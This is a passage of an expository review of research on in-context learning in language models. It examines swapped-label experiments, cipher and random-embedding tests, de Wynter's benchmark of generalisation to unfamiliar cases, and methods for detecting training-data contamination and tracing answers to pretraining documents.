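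Telling the model about the swap, with an instruction such as "negative means positive and positive means negative", improved the results when there were few demonstrations but made no difference when there were many. Kossen and colleagues conclude that preferences from training have a lasting effect that demonstrations can't overcome.

"Lasting" may be too strong. The prompts could hold at most 4,096 tokens, which left no room to test ten times as many demonstrations. The remaining gap was also mostly in confidence. A model that gives the swapped answer with 80% probability has learned the mapping for most purposes, even if it would have given the normal answer with 95% probability.

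They also changed the rule partway through a prompt. After equal numbers of normal and swapped demonstrations, the models favored whichever kind came last. A learner that weighted all its evidence equally would not do this, though favoring recent examples is sensible for a system that processes documents in which the subject changes.

### Why errors can rise before they fall

*Dual Operating Modes of In-Context Learning* (Lin and Lee, 2024) puts retrieval and learning into one mathematical model. In the Bayesian account of Xie and colleagues, demonstrations only change how much weight each known concept gets. Lin and Lee replace each concept with a group of similar tasks, so demonstrations can both change the weight of each group and shift the model's estimate of the task within a group.

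In their model every task consists of predicting a number y from an input x by a linear rule, y = w·x, plus some noise in training. Each group m has a typical slope w_m and a typical range of inputs. After some demonstrations, the best prediction for a new input x is

predicted y = (p₁·v₁ + p₂·v₂ + … ) · x

where p_m is the probability of group m given the prompt and v_m is its updated slope. With a single input variable, the update is

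v_m = (w_m + δ · Σ xᵢyᵢ) / (1 + δ · Σ xᵢ²)

The sums run over the demonstrations, and δ is the variance of slopes within a group divided by the variance of the noise. If tasks within a group are very similar, δ is small. A few demonstrations are then enough to select a group, which is retrieval, but it takes many to move the slope, which is learning.

A model can choose the wrong group at first. Suppose training contained tasks with slope −1, whose inputs were usually near +1, and tasks with slope +1, whose inputs were usually near −1. The prompt has slope +1 but inputs near +1, so its inputs match the wrong group. Let δ be 0.1 and let every demonstration be x = 1, y = 1. A model that starts out undecided predicts 0 for x = 1, a squared error of 1. If it settles on the wrong group after one demonstration, its slope becomes −0.9/1.1, or about −0.82, and the error rises to 3.3. After 10 demonstrations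 the slope is back to 0. After 90 it is 0.8, and the error is 0.04.

Lin and Lee proved that such a rise must occur if the tasks within each group are similar enough and the misleading group predicts worse than the model did with no demonstrations. They suggest this explains an odd drop in GPT-3's score on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage. GPT-3 scored 76.2% with no demonstrations, 72.5% with one and 86.4% with more. Xie and colleagues had attributed the drop to the unfamiliar layout of the prompt, which could also be right.

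An experiment with GPT-4 shows the change from retrieval to learning more directly. The demonstrations followed a biased version of addition, and Lin and Lee scored the answers both by ordinary addition and by the biased rule:

| Demonstrations | Error by ordinary addition | Error by the biased rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75.0% | 100.0% |
| 1 | 36.2% | 98.3% |
| 2 | 33.9% | 95.9% |
| 4 | 49.3% | 60.5% |
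| 8 | 79.3% | 24.4% |
| 16 | 85.1% | 16.8% |

With one or two demonstrations, GPT-4 mostly retrieved ordinary addition, but by eight it was mostly following the new rule. An experimenter who stopped at two would have concluded that the model only retrieves memorized skills.

The model also predicts that random labels will start to do harm once there are enough of them, because the system begins to fit them. Lin and Lee used models that accept longer prompts to test more than the 32 demonstrations of earlier studies, and errors rose. The earlier studies probably found flat results for random labels partly because their prompts were short.

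Real tasks are not straight lines. The mathematics also gives every possible slope some probability from the start, so enough demonstrations always outweigh the initial probabilities. The plateau that Kossen and colleagues found does not fit this well, unless the models needed far more demonstrations. A sceptic could add that shifting a slope is still selecting a known task, but from a continuous range instead of a short list.

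### Longer prompts and newer models

Longer prompts seem to weaken a model's old preferences. *In-Context Fixation* (Liu, 2026) cites Agarwal et al. (2024) as showing that prompts with many demonstrations can overcome biases. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) used Agarwal et al.'s test, in which a model has to learn swapped sentiment labels for financial news. The model came to follow the swapped labels, but it needed far more demonstrations than it did to adopt a persona. This suggests that the plateau is at least partly due to prompt length.

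Even when a long prompt includes answers, an improvement in performance doesn't prove that the model used them. *The broader spectrum of in-context learning* (2024) reports a finding by Agarwal and colleagues that listing many example problems without their solutions could also improve performance substantially.

Results for small models remain mixed. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) found that small models gave the swapped label on about 52% of film reviews, which is close to guessing. It also reports an "override rate" of exactly zero, but this number is meaningless because it counts answers that match both the true label and the swapped one, which is impossible on a two-label task. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) found that models with just over a billion weights did learn swapped labels on some tasks. *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient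 Adaptation* (2025) tested swapped answers on a task about whether a series of steps leads back to the starting point, and reports that prompting alone did very poorly while training the weights worked much better.

Liu gave six models of up to 8 billion weights eight demonstrations that all had the same label. When the correct answer was the other label, accuracy was 12% or less, compared with 51% to 86% when the labels were balanced. When the labels were a mixture of five nonsense words, the models put 42% to 67% of their probability on those words and less than 0.2% on the ordinary correct answer. Liu interprets these results as retrieval from the set of labels in the prompt, and as evidence against the Bayesian account.

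That interpretation is doubtful. If every example has the same answer, "always give this answer" is a reasonable rule to infer, as Liu partly concedes. A model that learned from nonsense labels should also stop using the ordinary ones. The experiment shows that which labels appear strongly affects models, even where the correctness of each label has little effect.

More recent models can act against their training. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) tested models that take both images and text, using pictures that contradicted what the models had learned. Sixteen demonstrations greatly raised the probability of the correct answer, to nearly 1 for questions about color, without harming answers about ordinary pictures. But the correct answer was visible in the picture, so the demonstrations may only have prompted the models to report what was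 there.

*Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations* (2026) used a less familiar task. Researchers disturbed a model's internal activity in one of two ways, and the model had to name which. Models that could already do this better than chance also learned from swapped labels, but more slowly or less well. Qwen3-32B learned faster when the labels were correct, or were synonyms of the correct ones, but showed no such preference with neutral labels like "X" and "Y". Like the older models, these models can learn a mapping from the prompt, but learn it more slowly when it conflicts with a preference they already have.

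The evidence on reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, is less direct. *From Harm to Help* (2025) found that worked solutions in the prompt lowered these models' scores on hard mathematics and science questions, even though the solutions were good and came from similar problems. The demonstrations may have interfered with methods the models already had. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) tested whether models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, could use a layout that they had to infer from a sequence in the prompt. Many of these models did much better than older open models when the layout was a line, but their accuracy fell sharply when it was a grid. Neither experiment changed the labels, so neither shows how readily a reasoning model replaces a familiar mapping with a new one.

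## Does the ability carry over to unfamiliar symbols and different cases?

Tests that change only the labels leave the inputs readable. A harder test changes the inputs too, like testing a pigeon on shapes after training it on colors. Researchers have done this with language models by encoding the inputs, using symbols new to the model, and drawing the test cases from a different source than the examples.

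### Reviews in code

Fang and colleagues disguised the inputs with a substitution cipher, which replaces words (strictly, tokens) with other words. In one condition the code is fixed. If "broken" becomes "violin" in one review, it becomes "violin" everywhere in the prompt. In the other condition a program draws a new substitute every time, so "broken" may be "violin" in one review and "Tuesday" in the next. Both conditions replace the same words, but only the fixed code is reversible. The difference is their measure of learning:

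gap = accuracy with the fixed code − accuracy with random substitutes

The subtraction matters because a coded review is still partly readable. The code covered 60% of the vocabulary in the Amazon reviews, yet Gemma 2 9B labeled 80.8% of them correctly with random substitutes, presumably by using the unchanged words. That part of the score could come from task retrieval.

With 20 examples and no instructions, Llama 3.1 8B labeled 72.3% of the Amazon reviews correctly under the fixed code and 64.7% with random substitutes, a gap of 7.6 points. With 50 examples it scored 82.6% and 72.5%, a gap of 10.1. The gaps with 20 examples for all four main models were:

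| Dataset | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | OLMo 7B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon reviews | +7.6 | +5.3 | +3.0 | +4.2 |
| Film reviews | +4.8 | +4.5 | +5.0 | +3.7 |
| HellaSwag (pick the best of four continuations) | +2.2 | +9.5 | +0.2 | −0.5 |
| WinoGrande (pick which of two nouns fits) | +1.8 | +1.2 | −0.3 | 0.0 |

The reviews show a consistent gap, but the other two datasets mostly don't. The paper reports OLMo's 0.2-point gap on HellaSwag as statistically significant, but the model scored only 26%, compared with 25% for guessing, so it could barely do the task in either condition.

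Llama 3.1 70B was more accurate than the 8B model in both conditions, but its gaps were no larger overall. If the gap measures task learning, it should be larger for the 70B model, because Pan and colleagues found that larger models were much better at learning arbitrary labels.

### Did the models decipher anything?

A fixed code makes the text decipherable, but it also ties each substitute to a label. If "broken" always becomes "violin", then "violin" will turn up mostly in bad reviews. A model can learn from the labeled examples that "violin" goes with "negative" and never discover that it stands for "broken". Random substitution destroys this link as well, so the gap includes whatever the model gained from it. The choice of examples makes the shortcut easier, since Fang and colleagues deliberately picked examples that contained the coded words of the test review. (They saw similar but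 less stable trends when they picked examples at random.)

The results mostly fit this simpler explanation. In a review, single words are good clues to the label. The gap nearly vanishes on HellaSwag and WinoGrande, where the answer is the number of an option and no word can predict which number is correct.

Qwen2.5's 9.5 points on HellaSwag are the exception. The model may have deciphered part of the code, but it could also have favored options that repeat words from the question, because a fixed code preserves those repetitions. In one of the paper's examples, "piano" becomes "titled" in the question and in two of the four options. Random substitutes remove that clue too.

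Several controls would separate these explanations:

- **Break the link with the labels.** Each substitute would appear equally often in good and bad reviews, and unlabeled sentences would show how it is used ("The cup arrived violin, so I glued it"). A model could then benefit from the code only by working out what "violin" stands for.
- **Keep the link but destroy the code.** Words in bad reviews would get random substitutes from one pool, and words in good reviews from another. Nobody could recover the original text. If models gained just as much, deciphering would be unnecessary to explain the gap.
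- **Change the code with every question.** Repeated words within a HellaSwag question would still match, but the examples would reveal nothing about the code in the test question.

A more direct test is to ask the model for the original text. Bafna, Shim and colleagues (2026) did this with a different cipher in *RASHID*. To create languages that no model could have seen, they took ten real ones and swapped the letters, vowels with vowels and consonants with consonants. Language models could not undo the cipher even with step-by-step instructions. Their main model was GPT-5.1, which is far stronger than any model Fang and colleagues tested. The two studies are only loosely comparable, however, because swapping letters breaks words into unusual tokens, while swapping whole words leaves much of a review intact.

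Transformers, the type of network behind these models, can learn to decipher if they are trained to. *Can Transformers Break Encryption Schemes via In-Context Learning?* (2025) describes a transformer trained on alphabet ciphers, with prompts that alternated coded and plain letters. The paper reports high accuracy even on coded letters that had not yet appeared in the prompt, where the network could not look up the answer. Nor could it have memorized all 26! (about 2^88) possible ciphers. It had apparently learned how often each letter occurs in English and combined that with the prompt. The review experiments could usefully also test words whose substitutes are missing from the examples.

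Fang and colleagues also examined Llama 3.1 8B with the logit lens, which converts the activity of a middle layer into a prediction of the next word. As a prompt with a fixed code went on, the deeper layers came to rank the substitute above the original word where the original belonged. There was no such trend with random substitutes. Repetition could also explain this difference, because a fixed code makes the substitute occur repeatedly in the prompt, and models tend to predict words that they have just seen repeatedly. The trend would be good evidence of deciphering if the substitute had risen only where the original belonged.

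Even the word-label shortcut is task learning in the strict sense, because nothing in training linked violins with complaints, so the model must have learned the link from the prompt. The gap on reviews is therefore decent evidence that models learn new mappings, but weak evidence that they learn codes.

### Symbols without a history

The substitutes in these codes are still familiar words, and a model's knowledge of violins may interfere. A cleaner test would use symbols the model has learned nothing about. A language model first looks up each token's embedding, a list of numbers that training has adjusted to carry information about meaning and grammar. In *Dual Process Learning*, Anand, Lepori and colleagues (2025) replaced the embedding with random numbers, so that only the surrounding text could help. If a model can still do the task, they call this structural in-context learning. People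 do this easily, for example when they infer from "the gluck is wug" that "gluck" must be a noun and "wug" an adjective.

They first tested BERT, an older type of language model that fills in missing words, using copies saved at many points in its training. For each copy, they trained a simple classifier, called a probe, on the model's internal activity to tell nouns from adjectives in ordinary sentences. Then they applied the probe to sentences of the form "The ___ is ___" with random embeddings in the gaps. Accuracy on these sentences peaked early in training and had dropped to chance by the end.

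Because the probe learned from real words, late in training it may have relied on each word's identity and missed information about context that was still there. Anand and colleagues avoided this problem in a second experiment by testing the model's own predictions. They gave Pythia-1.4B, a standard text-generating model, the syllogism "All X are Y. All Y are Z. Therefore, all X are" and checked whether it gave Z a higher probability than Y. With ordinary letters, its accuracy rose to nearly 100% over training. With a random embedding in place of X, accuracy rose briefly and then fell below the 50% expected from guessing, although the argument is valid whatever X is. The model may have copied Y from the first premise, where it follows "All X are."

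The ability probably fades because the model learns a better way to predict ordinary text. Early in training, word embeddings contain almost no information, so a word's position is the best clue to its part of speech. Later the embedding encodes the part of speech, which is in-weight learning. Anand and colleagues tracked this change using sentences like "The happy is dog", where a word's position suggests a different part of speech from its usual one. As training continued, BERT increasingly relied on the word rather than its position. Context also came to add little to the information in the embedding, and this happened sooner for frequent words, whose embeddings are updated most often.

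In a small model trained on artificial sentences, the ability to handle unknown words from context disappeared just as the embeddings began to separate into nouns and adjectives. A random embedding then lies far from both groups, and the rest of the network has not been trained on anything like it. Resetting all the embeddings every 1,000 training steps preserved the ability but prevented the model from storing anything in them. When Anand and colleagues stopped the resets partway through, the model memorized the common words and still handled unknown ones from context.

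Further training also fixed the problem in a model that had already been trained. GPT-2 large solved 93.3% of the syllogisms with ordinary letters but only 2% with a random embedding. After another 2,000 training steps on Wikipedia text, with about a tenth of the tokens replaced by random embeddings at each step, its score on unknown symbols rose to 92.7%. Ordinary training on the same text left it well below chance. GPT-2 evidently already had most of the ability it needed to solve the syllogisms, but the unfamiliar symbol had kept it from using that ability.

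It is less clear how much this matters for everyday prompts. The model splits an invented word like "gluck" into fragments that it has seen many times, so a model that fails on random embeddings may still do well with invented words. The closest real cases to random embeddings are tokens that hardly ever occurred in training, which some models can't even repeat on request. Niu and colleagues also found that models continued random patterns less well when the tokens were rare. Learning from the prompt therefore seems to need symbols that the weights already represent well, even when their meaning is irrelevant to the task.

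### A formal standard for learning

de Wynter's study, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, moves from unfamiliar symbols to unfamiliar cases. It adapts "probably approximately correct" learning, a definition that the computer scientist Leslie Valiant proposed in 1984. Suppose a true rule c gives every input x the label 0 or 1. A learner f sees labeled examples drawn from a distribution P, which determines how often each kind of input turns up. It then faces a set E of new inputs drawn from a distribution Q. Its error is the share that it gets wrong:

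error(f, E) = (number of inputs in E with f(x) ≠ c(x)) / (number of inputs in E)

The learner has learned the task if, whatever P and Q are,

Pr[error(f, E) ≤ ε] ≥ 1 − δ

Here ε is the error we accept, and δ is the risk we accept of exceeding it. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, a learner must get at least 90% of the answers right in at least 95% of attempts. When the learner is a language model, f is the model together with its prompt.

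de Wynter presents this as a rewording of Valiant's definition, but it is stricter. Valiant's learner must cope with any distribution, but its examples and its test cases come from the same one. Allowing them to differ without limit asks too much of anyone who has only the examples to go on, because P might leave out exactly the cases that Q contains. A more useful question is how quickly accuracy falls as the two move apart.

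### Nine tasks and their results

To measure this, de Wynter wrote small random programs that generate problems. Eight of the nine tasks have yes-or-no answers. Some use binary strings, and one uses an artificial alphabet with symbols such as "gfx", "ltintprk" and a shrugging emoticon, so that ordinary language is of little help. The models were GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Mixtral 8x7B and Phi-3.5 MoE, and each made 1.89 million predictions. Prompts held from 0 to 100 examples. The table gives the accuracy of the best type of prompt for each task, averaged over models, and the best score of three simple classifiers where de Wynter tried them:

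| Task | Language models | Simple classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Does the string contain "abcabb"? | 94% | 87% |
| Does the path visit every point of a graph once? | 89% | – |
| Is the vending machine's stated balance right? | 81% | 84% |
| Is the number of zeros even? | 80% | 95% |
| Do these moves fill the gap in a maze path? | 77% | – |
| Do these additions and removals give this list? | 73% | 72% |
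| Do these moves solve the maze? | 63% | – |
| Is the second half the first half reversed? | 61% | 72% |
| What is the vending machine's balance? | 16% | – |

De Wynter deliberately mislabeled 5% of the items, so a model that knows the rule perfectly should score about 95%. A score well above that would mean the model had memorized the items, including the wrong labels. The wrong labels probably did little harm to learning, since *MIR-Bench* (2025) found that models inferring a pattern from 64 examples were quite robust to incorrect ones. But this check catches only memorized items. A model could still recognize the task from new strings, because deciding whether a count is even is a textbook problem.

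The simple classifiers scored higher than the models' average on three of the five tasks used to test both, although the best single model outscored them on four. Both comparisons are uneven, because the classifiers trained on 2,000 examples while the prompts held at most 100, but most of the prompts also explained the rule, which the classifiers never received. *Randomly Sampled Language Reasoning Problems Elucidate Limitations of In-Context Learning* (2025) makes a more direct comparison on randomly generated formal languages. Its baselines search the same prompt for earlier occurrences of the last few symbols and predict whatever followed them.

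### What the examples contributed

A prompt that states the rule tests whether a model can apply it. Testing what a model can learn from the examples alone requires removing the explanation or making it useless. De Wynter used one type of prompt that contained only examples and another that replaced the instructions with nonsense such as "Every zumpus is a shumpus."

With enough examples, the nonsense prompts did nearly as well as the best prompts on four tasks. They reached 80% on counting zeros, 92% on finding "abcabb", 78% on checking the vending machine and 74% on filling the gap in a maze path. The "abcabb" result is the best evidence of learning, because the pattern is arbitrary and the model could get it only from the examples. But a classifier that gives each string the label of the most similar strings among its examples got 87%, so much of the score can be reached without identifying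 the hidden pattern.

The explanation mattered more on other tasks. With nonsense instructions, accuracy on the reversal task fell from 61% to 51%, which is chance level, and accuracy on the list task fell from 73% to 56%. The models' higher scores on these tasks came largely from being told the rule.

In seven of the nine tasks, average accuracy was highest with 50 or 100 examples, far more than the handful people usually put in a prompt. With two examples and no instructions, accuracy on the maze-gap task was 9%, much worse than guessing, because any answer in the wrong format counted as an error. When de Wynter excluded such answers, the average for prompts with only examples rose from 43% to 53%. But learning the format doesn't explain most of the improvement from adding examples. Across all prompt types, each step up in the number of examples (such as from 20 to 50) added 5.4 points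 on average, or 4.7 with format errors excluded.

GPT-4o did about as well when every example in the prompt had the same label as when the examples had both labels. Without instructions, it averaged 48% with one label and 47% with both, and it improved at the same rate as examples were added. This is hard to reconcile with learning from labeled pairs, because a model that relies on seeing which inputs get which label should have done worse with only one label. The averages mix short prompts with long ones and count format errors, so we can't tell from them what the model was doing instead, but they favor the sceptical reading.

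The ability comes from pretraining. de Wynter gave five of the tasks to a Qwen 2 model whose weights were still random. It answered with fragments of unrelated words and scored zero on all five. The trained version, given 20 examples and no instructions, scored 61.6% on counting zeros and 73.5% on finding the pattern.

### How badly did the models fail on different cases?

The test cases were at five distances from the examples. At distance 0, the same random program produced the examples and the test cases. At the other four distances, the probabilities inside the program differed by up to 0.85. Accuracy fell with distance for every standard type of prompt. It fell most for chain-of-thought prompts, in which the examples include worked steps and the model writes out its own steps before answering.

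de Wynter calls the models brittle, but the average losses were small. With examples alone, accuracy fell by about 0.4 points per step, or less than 2 points from the nearest cases to the furthest. With chain-of-thought it fell by 1.4 points per step, nearly 6 in all. GPT-4o lost the most with chain-of-thought prompts, about 11 points. Averages over many tasks can hide steeper drops, and a prompt that already scores near chance has little to lose. Still, a fall of 2 points is not much evidence against having learned a rule.

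The cause of the drop is also unclear, because the more distant cases were longer in several tasks. The average string grew from 40 to 179 characters in the pattern task and from 86 to 567 in the reversal task. Even someone who knows how to reverse a string will make more mistakes on a long one. Comparing near and distant cases of the same length would separate a poorly learned rule from mistakes in applying it. The zero-counting task comes close to this, since its strings stayed at about 17 or 18 characters.

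The other argument against robust learning is that the models score differently on tasks that are formally alike. A finite automaton, a machine that reads its input once with a fixed amount of memory, can find "abcabb" in a string or check the moves through a maze. The models averaged 94% on the first task and 63% on the second. Reversing a string and checking list operations both need a more powerful machine with a stack for memory, and average scores on those two tasks differed by 12 points.

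Two problems in the same formal class aren't necessarily equally easy to learn from examples. A maze is presented as more than 400 characters over several lines, and a person would also find it harder than spotting six letters in a row. A system that had learned a general method for such problems should still do about equally well on all of them, but the gap in scores is better evidence that one score doesn't predict another than that the system isn't learning.

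de Wynter concludes that in-context learning is learning, but not a robust mechanism for it, because models rely on statistical regularities in the prompt more than on the relations that define the task. The first half is well supported, at least for the tasks where nonsense instructions made no difference. The second half seems right for these four models, though their failures on reversal and lists without a stated rule support it better than the small losses on distant cases do.

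### Reasoning models

de Wynter left out reasoning models because experimenters can't control the steps they write before answering. The paper conjectures that they would do better but still struggle with complex tasks, distant cases and consistency across tasks. Later studies have tested such models on different problems, with results that partly bear this out.

*Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* tests transfer by requiring a model to use what it learned about a hidden layout of words for a new purpose. The prompt starts with a sequence of unrelated words, in which each word is followed by one of its neighbors in the layout. It then gives examples of a rule, such as pairing each word with the one two places below it, and the model must apply the rule to a word that the examples left out.

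The study also examined why reasoning models did so much worse on grids than on lines. When the prompt listed the coordinates of every word, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash applied the rule almost perfectly, so they could learn it from examples. When asked to describe the layout behind a walk, they usually recognized a grid of the right size, but the scoring didn't require them to place any word correctly. They apparently struggled mainly to build a usable map from the walk. Written reasoning did not reliably help, since Pro did worse without it but Flash sometimes did much better.

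*CL-bench* similarly found that models solved about 6% fewer of the tasks that required them to infer laws from data or act in a simulated environment than of the tasks that supplied the rules. GPT-5.1 solved 16.8% of the tasks based on observational data, and most models solved less than 12%. The newer GPT-5.2 did worse than GPT-5.1 overall. All these reasoning models date from 2025, so their scores are a poor guide to what the best models of late 2026 can do.

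## How can anyone tell what a model had already learned in training?

Most language models come without a public record of their training. Developers of open models often name their data sources, but Li and Flanigan (2023) point out in *Task Contamination* that collecting the same pages again is difficult because websites change.

Some developers do publish their training data. *Olmo 3* (2025) released its data mix, which supplied up to 5.9 trillion tokens for pretraining, followed by 100 billion more chosen to strengthen skills such as mathematics and coding. A person reading day and night at 250 words a minute would need more than 30,000 years to finish it, so researchers have to search it by machine and know what to search for.

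Researchers checking what a model learned in training mostly look for contamination, meaning test items or other examples of the tested task in the training data. Copies of test items can inflate any score. Other examples of the task don't matter if a test only measures whether the model can do the task, but they invalidate a test of whether it learned the task from its prompt.

### Comparing dates

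A model can't have trained on a dataset that didn't exist when its developers collected the training data. Li and Flanigan used this fact to test 12 models, including five from the GPT-3 series, on 16 classification datasets. The dataset was older than the training data in 136 of the 192 model-dataset pairs and newer in the other 56. For each pair, they checked whether the model beat the majority baseline, which is the score from always giving the most common label.

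Models beat the baseline far more often on older datasets than on newer ones, both with and without demonstrations. Even a newer dataset may have entered a model's training data, because its creators may have tested it on a company's model before releasing it, and the company may have trained on their inputs. Li and Flanigan therefore asked the models to produce training examples for each task, and excluded the five model-dataset pairs with newer datasets in which the model could produce them. The model beat the baseline by a statistically significant margin in only one of the remaining 51 pairs.

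The newer datasets may have been harder. Li and Flanigan left out some notoriously difficult tasks and measured how well fine-tuned models did on the rest. The year of release explained only 0.1% of the variation in those scores (R² = 0.001). This answers only part of the objection, because a task that is easy to learn from the many examples used in fine-tuning can still be hard to learn from a handful. One of the newer datasets, for example, is about statements in legal wills, which are further from everyday text than film reviews are.

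The 51 clean pairs also overrepresent weak models. The four models with the oldest training data account for 28 of them, because more datasets came out after their training data was collected. The open models in the study stayed close to the majority baseline even on old datasets. If a model can barely do tasks it may have seen, its failure on unseen ones is poor evidence that contamination explains the successes of better models. Models can also do better than guessing on clean data, as nearly all of those that Kossen and colleagues tested on their private Slack messages did.

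A comparison within the GPT-3 series is more convincing. From davinci-001 to davinci-002, scores rose on datasets from before 2021 and fell on later ones. A general improvement in following instructions should have raised scores on both groups of datasets.

Li and Flanigan also inspected the small fine-tuning sets of Vicuna and Alpaca, two open models built on LLaMA. Vicuna's set contained 33 examples of a task that involves judging whether one sentence follows from another, and Vicuna scored 10.6 points higher than LLaMA on that task. Alpaca's set contained eight examples of a film-review task, and Alpaca gained 14.6 points over LLaMA on that task. But Alpaca's largest gain, 24.2 points, was on a dataset for which the search found no examples. Either the search missed some, or something other than contamination can produce gains of this size.

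### Deciding by coin toss

Texts from different years differ in subject and style, so a method that seems to detect whether a text was in a model's training data may only be detecting the text's age. Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, removed this difference by assigning texts at random. They took OLMo 2 1B, an open model with about a billion weights, and repeated a 50-billion-token stage of its official training with the same data in the same order, except that they replaced some of the original text with one document from each of 7,814 pairs, chosen by coin toss. The documents in each pair were matched for source, length and difficulty. They compared the resulting model with the official one, which had trained without these insertions.

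Training the model once on a document it had never seen raised the probability of each token by about 2% on average. A test that wrongly flagged 1% of documents the model hadn't trained on caught only 3.8% of those it had, or 8.8% with a better statistic. The rates were this low even though the researchers could compare against the official model, and outsiders would rarely have such a close comparison.

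The test began to detect most documents once the model had trained on them somewhere between four and eight times. Whole collections were much easier to detect than single texts, and 13 matched pairs were enough to give an 80% chance of detecting that the model had trained on a collection. Testing whether a model trained on a benchmark is therefore more realistic than testing whether it saw one particular question.

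The experiment also separated the effect of training on a text from the effect of training on similar texts. The log probability the model assigned to scientific papers it had never trained on rose by 0.042 per token, apparently because it had trained on similar papers. Training on a paper itself added only another 0.023, so training on similar texts mattered more, at least in this small model.

Another way to isolate memory is to use a prompt that gives no clue to which answer is right. Capano and Böhler (2026) did this in *Probing Memorization of Tabular In-Context Learning* with a model that fills in missing table entries by using other rows as examples. Their prompt repeated a single row several times with a different answer each time, so nothing in it favored the right one. If the model still tended to choose correctly for rows it had trained on, it must have remembered them. After many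 rounds of training on the same fixed examples, the model showed moderate signs of memory in 8 of 10 tasks, but these signs largely disappeared under realistic training.

A similar test might work for language models, but it would detect only memorized examples. It would miss a skill like addition if the model had learned to add but retained none of the sums in its training data.

### Counting numbers in the training text

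With open data, researchers can also ask which parts of it a skill depends on. Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, studied arithmetic in models trained on the Pile, a public collection of 800 gigabytes of text. They counted how often each number occurs in the Pile and compared the common numbers with the rarer ones:

performance gap = accuracy on the most frequent 10% − accuracy on the least frequent 10%

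With two demonstrations, GPT-J got 35.9% of multiplications right, and the gap was 77.6 points. Its accuracy was more than 20 points higher when the first number was 24 than when it was 23. It got 88.2% of additions right, with a gap of 16.8 points. Even the rarest number in these problems occurred millions of times in the Pile.

Razeghi and colleagues also replaced the operation with a "#", so the model had to infer from the demonstrations whether to add or multiply. Going from 2 to 16 demonstrations raised accuracy on the hidden additions from 7.8% to 26.2%, but mostly for common numbers, so the gap between common and rare numbers grew from 18.1 points to 38.5. They conclude that it is unclear how far such models generalize beyond their training data.

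Frequency may not be the whole cause, however. Common numbers tend to be small or round, and people also find 20 times 30 easier than 37 times 43. Comparing 24 with 23 is a better test of frequency's effect because the two are almost the same size, but it is only one pair.

A gap in accuracy between common and rare numbers also doesn't prove that the model memorized answers. A model that had learned to multiply but represented rare numbers less precisely would show a gap too. Accuracy also fell with rarity on Niu and colleagues' random token patterns, which have no answers to remember (the correlation was about −0.7 in several models). *NanoKnow* (2026) reports that models also struggle to recall facts that are rarer in their training data. This is expected of memory, but in arithmetic the same pattern could come from either memorized answers or an unreliable procedure.

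### Where the ability to use examples comes from

Ordinary text contains few lists of questions and answers, so it is not obvious how pretraining could teach a model to use demonstrations. In *Parallel Structures in Pre-training Data Yield In-Context Learning*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024) suspected that the model learns this from pairs of phrases with a similar pattern. A medical article might mention "mortality rates again in 2015" and, some sentences later, "infant mortality in 2013". The first phrase works a little like a demonstration for the second.

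To find such pairs, they gave a small model one step of training on the earlier phrases and checked whether it then predicted the last token of a later phrase better:

strength = log p(last token, after the step) − log p(last token, before the step)

Where the strength was high, they replaced that last token with a random one. They then continued training four GPT-2 models on the altered text and tested them on nine simple tasks, such as changing a verb's tense, with 64 to 128 demonstrations.

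In-context accuracy above chance fell by 51% on average. Damaging the same number of randomly chosen tokens lowered it by only 2%. The models could still learn the tasks through fine-tuning. The largest scored 62.4% this way, compared with 62.1% after the random damage. The damage had therefore reduced the models' ability to use a prompt without reducing their ability to do the tasks.

This is good evidence that models acquire the ability to learn from a prompt during training. It is less clear that they originally acquire it from parallel phrases. The models had already finished pretraining when they were trained on the damaged text, and its many parallel phrases with senseless endings may have taught them to stop relying on earlier examples. Training new models from scratch without the parallel phrases would settle this, but Chen and colleagues could not afford it. Their largest model had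 only about 1.5 billion weights.

Some developers save copies of a model throughout its training, so researchers can track when an ability develops. Yang and colleagues did this with their test of whether a model copies an example or follows a rule. Each prompt defines endings for invented words, such as one for "big" and another for "many", and the model must produce a combination that the prompt has not shown. The endings change with every prompt, so the model can't have memorized them. After 336 to 630 billion tokens of training, the word naming the requested combination began to influence OLMo-2-7B's answer more than the closest example did. Accuracy rose above chance only at about 1.5 trillion tokens, and the model could write the right form unaided at about 3.6 trillion.

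Yang and colleagues also trained a smaller model on another billion tokens of natural text containing definitions, but it still followed the closest example. Models did learn to apply the rule from artificial documents that defined endings and then required the model to supply them. Reading definitions is apparently not enough without practice using them.

### Tracing answers to documents

The best way to find out whether a document mattered would be to train the model again without it, which is far too expensive to do for millions of documents. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, estimated the result with influence functions:

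influence of document x ≈ −∇f · H⁻¹ · ∇L(x)

Here L(x) is the model's loss on the document, so −∇L(x) is the direction in which training on x pushes the weights. H describes how sharply the total training loss curves around the final weights, and its inverse estimates how far the push would move them. The function f is the log probability of the model's answer, and ∇f describes how it changes as the weights move. A document has a large positive influence if training on it makes the answer more probable.

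Ruis and colleagues ranked 5 million documents in this way for two models from the company Cohere, with 7 billion and 35 billion weights. They gave each model 40 factual questions, such as the height of the tallest mountain, and 40 simple mathematical ones, and searched the 500 most influential documents for the answers:

| Model | Factual questions with the answer in the top 500 | Mathematical questions with the answer in the top 500 |
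|---|---|---|
| 7 billion weights | 55% | 7.4% |
| 35 billion weights | 30% | 0% |

Answers to some of the mathematical steps appeared elsewhere in the 5 million documents but had little influence. Text that explained or carried out the same kind of calculation had more. For questions about the slope of a line, the top 100 documents included a formula or code for slopes in 16 of 20 cases for the smaller model and in all 20 for the larger one. A document that influenced one slope question also tended to influence others with different numbers. Factual questions mostly showed no such pattern.

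The 5 million documents were a small sample of the training data and may not have included the most influential ones. If so, the models might depend on rare documents that contain the answers. Ruis and colleagues consider this unlikely because the influential documents they found were clearly relevant and a model would hardly need rare texts for arithmetic like (7 − 4) × 7. Their argument is persuasive for calculations this simple, but it would be weaker for difficult problems, which few documents discuss.

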